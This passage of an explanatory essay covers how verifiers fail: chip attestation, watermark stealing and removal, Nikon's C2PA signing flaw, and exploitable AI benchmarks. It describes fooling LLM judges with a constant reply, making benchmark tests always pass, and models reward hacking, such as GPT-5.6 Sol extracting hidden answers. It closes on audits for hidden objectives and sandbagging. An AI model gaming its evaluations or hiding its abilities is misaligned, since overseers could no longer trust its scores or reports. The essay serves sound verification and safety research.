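The makers' position is most convincing for a customer who fears outsiders. For example, a hospital that sends patient records to a model in a large cloud data centre might worry about criminals on the internet and other customers on the same server, who would rarely be able to reach the hardware. If the hospital trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings, memory encryption still helps protect the records against an intruder who has taken over the operating system.

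De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways to get around physical security. A technician could install the interposer, someone could plant it before the server is delivered, or a government could compel access. The attacker needs physical access only once, briefly, and can carry out the rest of the attack in software.

The attack in TEE.fail also works without a visit to the hospital's provider. The attacker could buy a suitable server, extract its key at home, and use the key to sign reports for any computer. If they could also divert the hospital's traffic to their own computer, it would pass a check that accepts every machine certified by Intel. A hospital using such a check therefore relies on the physical security of every certified machine, including second-hand ones.

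It can reduce this risk by accepting only particular machines. Chuang and colleagues report that, after they disclosed the attack, some services began checking whether a chip was in a secure cloud facility and others were working on lists of approved processors. *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsement by an organisation. These measures would make a key stolen from an unrelated server much less useful. However, they don't protect against an insider at the approved facility, and they again require some of the trust in the operator that attestation was supposed to make unnecessary. The hospital may find this trade-off acceptable.

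A certificate that chips are in a secure data centre does little to show an inspector that nobody has tampered with them. Suppose a state agrees to run only certain AI models, and a foreign inspector asks for attestations from its data centre. The building may be very secure against strangers, but the inspector is checking the owner, who controls the software and can work on the hardware for as long as they like.

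The owner could also run an approved system on one machine and use its GPU attestation to cover another, as TEE.fail demonstrated. Chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, but the owner, who has physical access to the hardware, is the main attacker an inspector has to consider. An attestation from today's server chips might expose a careless violation, but it is weak evidence of compliance if the owner is willing to spend a few hundred dollars on cheating.

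Baker and colleagues plan for states determined to hide violations. They think security features built into AI chips could eventually give inspectors the best view of what the chips are doing, but warn that the chips' suppliers may be untrustworthy and that insecure chips may need replacing. They list several unsolved problems, including how to make tamper-proof enclosures for servers and how to scan a chip to check that its physical layout matches the published design.

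They would also add checks that don't depend on the chips' attestations, such as network monitoring devices vetted by both sides, staff interviews, and whistleblower protection. An interposer wouldn't defeat an interview, but an interview works only if someone knows about the violation and is willing to reveal it. Nobody appears to have published a test of location checks or tamper-evident enclosures against an owner who was trying to defeat them.

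## Watermarks and signed photographs

Unlike a hardware attestation, which is evidence about a machine, a watermark or a photograph's signature is evidence about a single text or picture. Strangers may copy, crop and repost that text or picture before anyone checks it.

A *watermark* is a statistical signal that a generator places in the text or image itself. People don't notice it, but a detector with the right key or software can find it. *Signed provenance* is a record of where the content came from, attached to the file. The camera or program that made the file signs the record with a cryptographic key. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

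An attacker can try to remove the mark or to forge it:

| | Removal | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark on AI content | AI content passes as unmarked | Human work looks AI-generated, or a company gets the blame for text its model never wrote |
| Camera's signature | A genuine photograph loses its evidence | A fake looks like a genuine photograph |

Someone spreading a fake picture therefore wants to remove a watermark but forge a camera's signature. Watermarks can also be forged, and *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) points out that once people know this, it becomes an excuse to evade accountability for genuine output.

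Removing a signed record takes no skill. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a paper about Google's image watermark, notes that software often strips such records by accident. Forging one should be much harder, because the forger needs a valid signature. A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot, which would leave out a signed record. But anyone who works out the watermark's pattern may be able to imitate it.

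### Counting green words

A common type of text watermark uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose a green one. The division changes from one position to the next. Readers rarely notice the bias because a sentence can usually continue in several sensible ways.

The detector uses the same key to recreate the lists and count the green tokens. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green at each position, a text of L tokens written without the key should contain about γL green tokens. The detector measures how far the actual count, g, exceeds this:

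z = (g − γL) / √(L·γ·(1 − γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of 100 tokens should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 5. A watermarked text with 75 green tokens scores z = 5, which chance alone would produce about once in three million texts. Limiting false alarms to one in a thousand requires a score of about 3.1, or at least 66 green tokens.

If someone paraphrases the text and replaces half of its tokens, the 50 surviving tokens still include about 37.5 green ones, but only half of the new tokens are green by chance. The total falls to 62.5 and the score to 2.5, so the detector misses the watermark. Removing the watermark is harder in a longer text. The same paraphrasing would leave a 400-token text with about 250 green tokens, compared with the 200 expected by chance, and the score would still be 5.

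This example understates the damage, because each replaced token also changes the green lists for the tokens that follow. If each list depends on the previous four tokens, one replacement affects the next four positions. Shortening this context would make the watermark harder to remove but easier to forge, because a forger has fewer lists to learn when each one depends on fewer tokens.

### Stealing the rules for $42

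*Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed how an attacker could learn the green lists without the key. The attacker collects replies from the watermarked model and compares them with text from an ordinary model. If a token follows certain words much more often in the watermarked text, it is probably green after those words. The attacker then makes another model favour such tokens.

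The researchers, from ETH Zurich, used 30,000 queries, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. About 10,000 would have worked nearly as well. Their attack did not use the watermark's detector. They counted a forgery as successful only if a detector set to one false alarm in a thousand identified it as watermarked and GPT-4 rated the text at least 6.5 out of 10. Over 80% of attempts succeeded against the leading scheme, which earlier researchers had considered safe.

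In one test, the watermarked model refused all of a set of harmful requests. The attacker's model refused 4% of them, and 87% of its attempts produced text that carried the first model's watermark. A forger could have used this text to blame a company for answers its model would have refused to write.

Knowing the green lists also helps an attacker remove the watermark, because a paraphraser can then avoid green tokens. On texts of about 1,000 tokens, the existing paraphrasing model DIPPER almost never removed the watermark by itself, but it succeeded over 80% of the time with the stolen rules. An attacker who learns the rules can both forge and remove the watermark, so the trade-off between forgery and removal gives less protection than designers had hoped. Jovanović and colleagues attacked models they ran themselves and knew of no company using a text watermark at the time.

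### SynthID-Text

Google has since added a text watermark, SynthID-Text, to its Gemini app and website. Google DeepMind (2024) describes it as adjusting the probability of each token as the model writes. The system chooses among candidate tokens through a kind of knockout tournament, in which secret scores decide each round. It uses a longer context than the earlier scheme it builds on, and sometimes stops watermarking when a context recurs.

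In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) tried the stealing attack on their own copy of the system. With 30,000 queries, only 4% of forgeries succeeded. Tripling the number of queries raised this to 15%. Given enough text, the researchers could tell even the successful forgeries from genuine output by their statistical traces.

An ordinary paraphraser erased SynthID-Text's watermark from more than 90% of long texts even when the attacker had not stolen any of its rules, and stolen rules raised this to nearly 100%. So SynthID-Text did well against the forgery that had defeated earlier schemes, but failed against simple paraphrasing, which some of those schemes had resisted. Google's own supplementary results had already shown signs of this weakness. According to Jovanović and colleagues, paraphrasing 1,000-token texts reduced a standard measure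 of detection to 0.7, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

The low forgery rate of 4% is better evidence about one attack than about how safe the watermark is, because nobody had adapted that attack to SynthID-Text. The researchers asked whether training another model on the watermarked output would work better, and *DITTO* (2025) tried this. The trained model's text triggered the detector about as reliably as genuine watermarked text. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) develops a stealing attack that changes its strategy as it writes, whereas earlier ones followed a fixed rule.

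Recent tests of watermark removal seem to contradict each other. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), paraphrasing removed SynthID from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had found it. The best attack in *Vaporizer* (2026), also a paraphraser, succeeded on only 14% of texts.

The tests measured success differently, which may explain much of this gap. *Vaporizer* counted a removal only if the text's score fell below 0.5. If this is the average score from Google's design, unmarked text should also score about 0.5, so the test would count many texts that never had a watermark as still marked. A paraphrase could evade a practical detector while still scoring well above 0.5. The other test used an implementation from the MarkLLM toolkit, which found the watermark in only about 20% of marked texts even before paraphrasing and wrongly flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human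 texts. Google's service may well perform better. The 2024 result of over 90% seems the most informative, because that test used a realistic limit on false alarms and checked that the paraphrases kept their meaning.

In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang claim a more complete break. They prove that one of SynthID-Text's detectors, which takes a simple average of the scores, becomes vulnerable as the number of tournament rounds grows, and describe a black-box attack that exploits this. The 2024 tests used a weighted average and a trained detector instead, so this proof doesn't automatically apply to every version. Google doesn't appear to have replied publicly to any of these tests of its text watermark.

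### Erasing the Invisible

Public contests to defeat watermarks go back at least to the music industry's SDMI challenge of 2000. The best-known contest for AI images is "Erasing the Invisible", held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. It had a black-box track, and a "beige-box" track in which contestants knew something about the watermarks.

The organisers scored entries on how much of the watermark remained and how much the picture was damaged, with lower scores being better. Both scores are necessary because a contestant could remove every watermark by returning blank images. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes an entry that came fifth out of 65. It removed the watermark from all 150 test images, for a perfect score of 0, and scored 0.130 for lost quality. Because perfect removal earned only fifth place, image quality presumably decided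 the order at the top.

*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), by the team that won both tracks, concludes that determined attackers can remove watermarks while preserving how a picture looks, even when they know nothing about the watermarking method. The contest tested only removal, so its results don't show how easily the watermarks could be forged.

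### SynthID on images

Google's image watermark works differently from its text watermark. One program adds the signal to a finished image and another looks for it. By October 2025, Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames.

Gowal and colleagues tested a version of their watermark offered to partners on 30 everyday image changes, including cropping, compression and photo filters. It detected 99.98% of marked images with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. They treat deliberate attacks as a separate problem, and used red teaming to find attacks to add to their automatic tests. They say perfect security is impossible, and their main aim is to make black-box attacks "computationally infeasible at scale".

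One common attack runs the image through another generative model, which rebuilds it and may remove the watermark. Google strengthened SynthID against weak versions of this attack, such as those that use a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it.

In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried nine attacks on 20 images from Google's Imagen 3. Eight removed the watermark from every image. The ninth, which used a variational autoencoder, failed on all 20. Google's defence seems to have worked against the type of attack it targeted but not against stronger ones.

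The sample is small, and even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate of about 86%. Google's detection code isn't public, so the researchers asked Gemini whether each image carried the watermark. Earlier tests of UnMarker, one of the eight successful attacks, found lower success rates. United Nations University's *UnMarker: the AI tool that exposes the fatal flaw in deepfake defense* reports that it reduced SynthID's detection rate from 100% to around 21%. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* says only that it worked more than half the time on several systems, including Google's.

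The newest attacks are also a problem for Google's aim because they are fast. UnMarker took over 700 seconds per image on a powerful GPU. The faster of Cao and colleagues' two attacks takes half a second, so one such GPU could process about 170,000 images a day. If the result holds for larger samples, large-scale attacks are already practical.

The same researchers attacked eight academic watermarks that each carry a message in bits. Their slower method reduced the average share of bits the detector read correctly from 99.8% to 53.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But averages like this can exaggerate how much of the watermark was removed. As Cao and colleagues point out about a rival attack on video, if a detector reads only 17% of the bits correctly, reversing every bit makes 83% correct. Three of their own eight results are below 50%, and reversing the bits for those three raises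 the average to about 57%, still far below the original 99.8%.

They also tried to detect attacked images by rebuilding each image with a generative model and measuring how much it changed. For one watermark, this caught more than 90% of the attacked images with few false alarms, but images from the faster attack were harder to detect. The detector could show that someone had tampered with a picture, but couldn't restore the information about who made it.

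The researchers write that they will report their findings to Google, which has not published a reply. Google did deny an earlier claim by a software developer who said he could strip SynthID from images and insert it into others. Weatherbed describes that claim in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, an April 2026 article in The Verge, and gives the verdict "Kind of, but not really."

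The claim about insertion matters because the contest and the newer tests of image watermarks measured only removal. Google tries to prevent forgery by making each watermark depend on the picture, so copying it onto another picture shouldn't work. Gowal and colleagues also suggest keeping a database of fingerprints from generated images and accepting a watermark only if the picture matches one of them. This would catch a forged watermark on a genuine photograph, but Google would have to store fingerprints for a huge number of images.

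Watermarks can still be useful against people who don't try to remove them. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell from summer 2026. Users shared screenshots of it on several platforms, but the watermark survived. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026, which makes such discoveries more likely. A more careful hoaxer could use a generator that adds no watermark.

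### A pug in the cockpit

Nikon introduced signed photographs for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, presenting them as a way to confirm that images are authentic and protect people from falsified ones. Users requested a digital certificate through Nikon's online service and loaded it onto the camera, which could then sign a C2PA record for each picture.

Within a week, a Z6III owner named Adam Horshack had gotten his certified camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken. Nikon Rumors published his report on 3 September in *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025). He used the camera's multiple-exposure feature, which blends several shots into one picture and lets the photographer choose an existing file from the memory card as the first.

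Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* describes the test. Horshack used a second Z6III, which had no certificate, to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He moved the memory card to the certified camera, selected that picture as the first exposure, and took the second with the lens cap on. The black frame added nothing, so the combined image looked just like the first picture. The certified camera signed it, and an online tool from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the C2PA standard, accepted it as genuine.

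Horshack got a genuine signature from the camera without stealing its signing key, because the camera didn't check where the first exposure came from. The attackers in TEE.fail, by contrast, stole a chip's attestation key.

This first forgery was still a photograph. Anyone can get a valid signature on a fake picture by photographing a good print of it with a certified camera, and no software fix would fully prevent that. Horshack then generated an image of a pug flying an airliner, encoded it in Nikon's raw file format, and inserted the data into a file from the uncertified camera. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the certified camera signed this image too. The signed picture was an exact digital copy of the AI image, with none of the flaws that photographing a screen might introduce. A checker that also looked for watermarks might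 have caught it, but only if the generator had added one.

### Taking the signatures back

PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reports that Nikon suspended its C2PA service on 5 September. This stopped new users from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could continue signing photographs. A camera lost its certificate only when its owner connected it to Nikon's service, so a forger could keep a certificate by not connecting.

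About two weeks later, Nikon emailed users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch. It told them that the credentials on their existing photographs were "no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". Photographers who had used the camera honestly lost the evidence for every picture they had signed with those certificates.

C2PA's security notes for version 2.0 of its standard explain that trusted time-stamps let an issuer revoke only some of the signatures made with a certificate. If someone stole a key in March, for example, the issuer could reject later signatures and still accept those from February. But Nikon's flaw had been present from the start, so no date separated safe signatures from suspect ones, and nothing in a signature showed whether the picture was genuine.

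Meanwhile, the forgeries continued for a while to pass public checkers, even though Nikon had told honest photographers that their credentials were worthless. Horshack found that the checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates by default, although the underlying software could. When he turned this check on, his forged pictures failed. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the check automatic. heise online's *Photo news* also reported that other checking sites still accepted the fakes.

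Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could to respond. Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* blames the company for the original mistake, arguing that it lacked a reliable group of outside testers. The criticism seems fair, since a camera owner found the flaw within days by trying an unusual combination of settings.

C2PA now runs a conformance programme for products that create or check its records. It requires products to follow the specification and meet security requirements, and it publishes a list of those that pass. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, an applicant must describe the product's security architecture, including how it creates and stores keys and how it prevents misconfiguration, abuse and exploitation. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate company SSL.com, describes two assurance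 levels, the higher of which requires stricter controls, including hardware protection.

It is unclear whether anyone has to attack a product before it is added to the list. Better key storage wouldn't have stopped Horshack, who never accessed the key. A written account of how the camera prevents abuse might have led Nikon to consider the multiple-exposure feature, but only if its writer had thought of combining a signed exposure with an unsigned file. A tester with two cameras and a lens cap could have found the problem without that insight, by trying each feature that accepts an existing picture.

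## Benchmarks that award points for unsolved tasks

A benchmark is also a verifier. A model submits its work on a set of tasks, and a scoring program or an AI judge accepts or rejects each piece. A forgery here is a high score without the ability it is supposed to measure. Lean checks a proof against exact rules, but benchmark designers usually have to approximate because nobody can fully specify what a good answer or a proper bug fix looks like. They write tests that good work should pass and hope that bad work will fail them.

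### A constant reply that beat the leading models

Some benchmarks use a language model as judge because human votes take weeks to collect. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) attacked three such benchmarks with a *null model*, a program that returns the same text for every question. The paper assumed an attacker who could query the judge, a version of GPT-4, but couldn't see its weights or the benchmark's questions.

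The researchers first tried replies containing self-praise or a request to be picked. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge compares two answers to each of 805 questions, these won less than 1% of the time. A reply that imitated the template that presents the answers to the judge worked much better. It contained a made-up comparison between two blank answers, which the judge often treated as the real one. The judge also tended to pick whichever answer came first, and the researchers arranged the fake comparison so that their entry could win from either position.

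They then added a string of characters to the reply. They found the string by testing random changes to it on a few questions from a different, public dataset and keeping those that helped.

| Benchmark | Null model, handwritten reply | Null model, after the search | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, corrected for length) | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
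| MT-Bench (score from 1 to 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval corrects win rates for length to stop models from winning with long-winded answers. The null model's forged reply was short, so the correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

Anyone who read these replies would have noticed the trick. Zheng and colleagues call their experiments primarily a proof of concept and warn that a determined cheater could use a language model to write subtler replies.

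### An agent that did nothing

In newer benchmarks, a model works as an agent, using tools to carry out a task over many steps. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for trusting the results. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test (*task validity*), and the scoring should count a task as solved if and only if the agent completed it (*outcome validity*).

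τ-bench, which tests customer service, failed in an unusually simple way. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent should recognise this and refuse. The scoring program counts a refusal as correct if the records haven't changed. An agent that returns empty replies never changes anything, so it passes every impossible task. These make up 38% of the airline section, and the empty agent duly scored 38%. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

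The GPT-4o agent may still have solved some of the solvable tasks, but its score doesn't show how many. Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could pass a further 2% of airline tasks by copying the whole database into its reply, because the scorer checked whether the right text appeared anywhere in the reply.

Running an agent that does nothing takes no skill in attacking software, so it seems a reasonable minimum test for any benchmark. However, it finds only faults that give points for doing nothing. It would miss a fault in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. An agent that replaced them with tests that always pass could score 100% without solving a task.

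Other faults changed scores without anyone attacking the benchmark. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or memory layout, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer, changes to websites since the benchmark's release had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the browser section, which made the best open-source agent's score in that section 28 points too low.

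Of the ten benchmarks the researchers assessed, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The researchers also repaired CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. Its scorer had counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the database never ran it, which inflated scores by 32.5 points. The researchers became suspicious when agents kept succeeding at the same attack in trial runs, and found another fault that had inflated scores by 10 points.

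### An AI agent that attacks scoring code

Inspecting benchmarks by hand takes time, and new ones appear every month. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that automates the work by directing a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent first maps how the scoring works and where the scorer handles anything the tested model could control. It then searches for eight kinds of flaw drawn from past incidents. Finally, it builds an exploit and keeps improving it to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks.

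The researchers required each exploit to run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model in a normal evaluation. Changing the benchmark beforehand didn't count.

BenchJack produced a working exploit for all ten benchmarks they tried and near-perfect scores on nine, without solving a single task. Only AgentBench stayed below 90%, because its tasks vary more. The main weaknesses were:

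| Main weakness | Benchmarks, with number of tasks |
|---|---|
| The scorer trusts results that the agent can alter | SWE-bench Verified (500), OSWorld (369) |
| The agent and the scorer share an environment | Terminal-Bench (89), SkillsBench (88) |
| A shared environment, and results that the agent can alter | SWE-bench Pro (731), FrontierSWE (17) |
| The agent can reach the answers, and the scoring logic has gaps | MLE-Bench (75) |
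| The agent can reach the answers, and the scorer matches text loosely | WebArena (812) |
| The scorer runs or parses material that the agent controls | NetArena (5,030), AgentBench (903) |

In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real bugs in open-source software, and the benchmark then runs tests on the repaired program. The tests run in the same container as the model's code, and the scorer accepts whatever results come out. Nine lines of added code were enough to change every failure into a pass, and this attack would have worked however good the tests were.

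BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. This may explain why *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of 331 exploitable tasks, gives a much lower figure for a similar problem. It reports that a review of one benchmark found an agent could bypass over 15% of the scoring programs. Each task in the benchmarks it covers comes with its own tests, and a reviewer who examines these one at a time could easily miss a weakness in the environment they all share.

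Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but BenchJack found new exploits when it attacked again. Only four of the patches had reduced the share of exploitable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. A maintainer who reran only the old exploit would have concluded that both were fixed.

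The four benchmarks that held up better were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After up to three rounds of attacks and patches, fewer than 10% of their tasks were exploitable, and the figure was zero for WebArena and OSWorld. The researchers attribute the difference to design choices that are hard to add later with a patch, such as separating the agent from the scorer. The zeros mean that one attacker, built on Claude Code, found no more exploits, but a stronger one might. The researchers made the patches as experiments, and nothing suggests that the benchmarks' maintainers have adopted them.

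### Three figures for one model

Models also find exploits during ordinary evaluations, not only when a tool like BenchJack searches for them. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench although the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the software's revision history. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes cases found by a US government testing centre at NIST. On Cybench, a set of 40 security challenges, the centre counted three instances of GPT-5 finding a solution online, one of o3, and none of any other model it tested. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a more recent British test tried to get around the rules.

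When cheating is common, a model's score depends heavily on how the evaluator counts the cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

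| How METR counted detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

As a simplified example of how the same runs can produce such different figures, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that would take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so tasks of this length are beyond its horizon. If the evaluator discards the five attempts with cheating, the rate is three out of five, or 60%. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%. Under either of the last two rules, 40-hour tasks fall within the horizon.

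Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the highest estimate is far longer than any task METR tested.

Each way of counting has a drawback. Treating cheating as failure gives no credit for tasks that the model could have solved honestly, so the result may understate what the model can do. Treating it as success measures how well the model gets points by any means. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Any cheating that METR missed counted as success in all of these figures, even the estimate of 11.3 hours.

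METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get a different rate from the same model. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but based this on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. Those scores are a useful second source, though other benchmarks can also reward cheating.

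### Tests that reject correct answers

Benchmarks also contain plain faults that nobody exploits. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct work:

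- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular details of implementation. One imported a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

This is a completeness problem, since the benchmark rejects correct solutions. Wang and colleagues reverse the finding when they cite the audit as showing that incorrect solutions could pass. The audit was poorly suited to finding that kind of error because it examined problems that a model often failed. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that looked for such errors and found that incorrect fixes passed the tests for 5.2% of the benchmark's problems.

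The unfair tests also favored any model that had seen the solutions during training, which was possible because SWE-bench Verified uses public code. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply the function name that the description omits. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes.

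The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of these could be solved without prior knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so much of the remaining improvement would have had to come from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

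OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and teams of five engineers judged 249 broken.

This time, some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Weak tests were the problem the engineers cited most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents for 4.1%. The leading score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, good guesses or memory.

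OpenAI has an interest in these results because its own models compete on both benchmarks. But it published detailed examples from the first audit that others can check, and the second audit discredited a benchmark OpenAI had recommended.

### What the maintainers changed

Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, has published the fullest account of abuse on its leaderboard. Its maintainers distinguish *reward hacking*, in which the model exploits a loophole, from *cheating*, in which whoever submits the results gives the agent an unfair advantage.

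OpenBlock stored encrypted solutions inside its agent and later apologised publicly. QuantFlow's agent received each task's tests during setup, which the company called an accident. The benchmark's maintainers removed both entries. ForgeCode's agent downloaded solutions from the internet in several runs, and the maintainers changed the scores for those runs to zero.

Anyone submitting results must now include a full record of every successful run. An AI judge reads the records for signs of reward hacking, and submitters can challenge its findings. This makes abuse harder to hide, but the judge is another verifier that someone could attack. Zheng and colleagues fooled an AI judge with a fixed piece of text, and Wang and colleagues argue that reward-hacking detectors are unreliable.

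Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes repairs to 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. The faulty tasks relied on outdated external software, had time or computing limits that were too tight for valid solutions, or had instructions that didn't match the tests. After the repairs, no task remained unsolved. These changes help honest agents, but BenchJack had exploited a different problem, the environment shared by the agent and the scorer. Terminal-Bench 3.0 introduced continuous revision, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed more tasks and removed those that had become too easy.

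For SWE-bench Pro, the software vendor Morph reports that the company Scale released a validated set of 642 tasks in September 2026.

Model developers sometimes fix flawed benchmarks themselves. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, says that all four agentic benchmarks the company used could be exploited through leaked revision histories or web searches. Poolside removed the histories, offered the fixes to the maintainers and reported only scores from the patched versions.

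Other researchers have begun to plan for cheating when they design a test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known loopholes in Terminal-Bench tasks so that researchers can see when an agent uses one and whether telling it not to makes a difference. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, was tested during construction by agents instructed to attack it. AI reviewers then read every run on the leaderboard, and people checked each reported exploit.

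*OWE-Bench* counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose, because models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they reveal. Attempts count even if the agent reversed them or the system blocked them. The paper lists every attempt found and the points it earned, so readers who prefer a stricter definition can recalculate the scores. It also lists eleven borderline cases that it does not count.

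## Auditing games with a planted flaw

In an *auditing game*, a red team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, such as a secret goal or a tendency to do badly on certain tests. A blue team then investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. Because the red team knows the answer, the result measures how well the blue team and its methods work.

In an ordinary audit, nobody knows which flaws the model actually has. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. They report no confirmed sabotage in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, but that result alone can't show whether the models behaved well or the tests were too weak to catch them. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the same problem with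 the company's own audits: "Did our audit catch everything?" A clean result is stronger evidence if the same auditors have found similar flaws that someone planted deliberately.

A bypass occurs when auditors miss a flaw, and a false alarm occurs when they flag a sound model. Their *hit rate* is the share of flawed models they catch, and their *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound models they flag. A game can measure the false-alarm rate only if it includes sound models.

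### Anthropic's hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025) describes an early and influential game. The red team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, and then to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic also considered it nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. It therefore gave the same task to AI agents, which can start afresh for each run. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. The agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

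The agents' wins depended on interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations, and on a tool for searching the model's training data by meaning. An outside auditor who can only send prompts has neither. Anthropic also used the game to develop the agents, so these figures may overstate how well they would perform elsewhere.

Taylor and Bloom point out in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper* that the game included no sound models. The game therefore couldn't show how often the teams would have wrongly flagged one.

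### A model that hides its ability

AISI ran a game about *sandbagging*, which is when a model conceals what it can do. If a model sandbags on a test of dangerous abilities, its developer may release it with too few safeguards. Taylor, Black and colleagues published the results in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* in December 2025.

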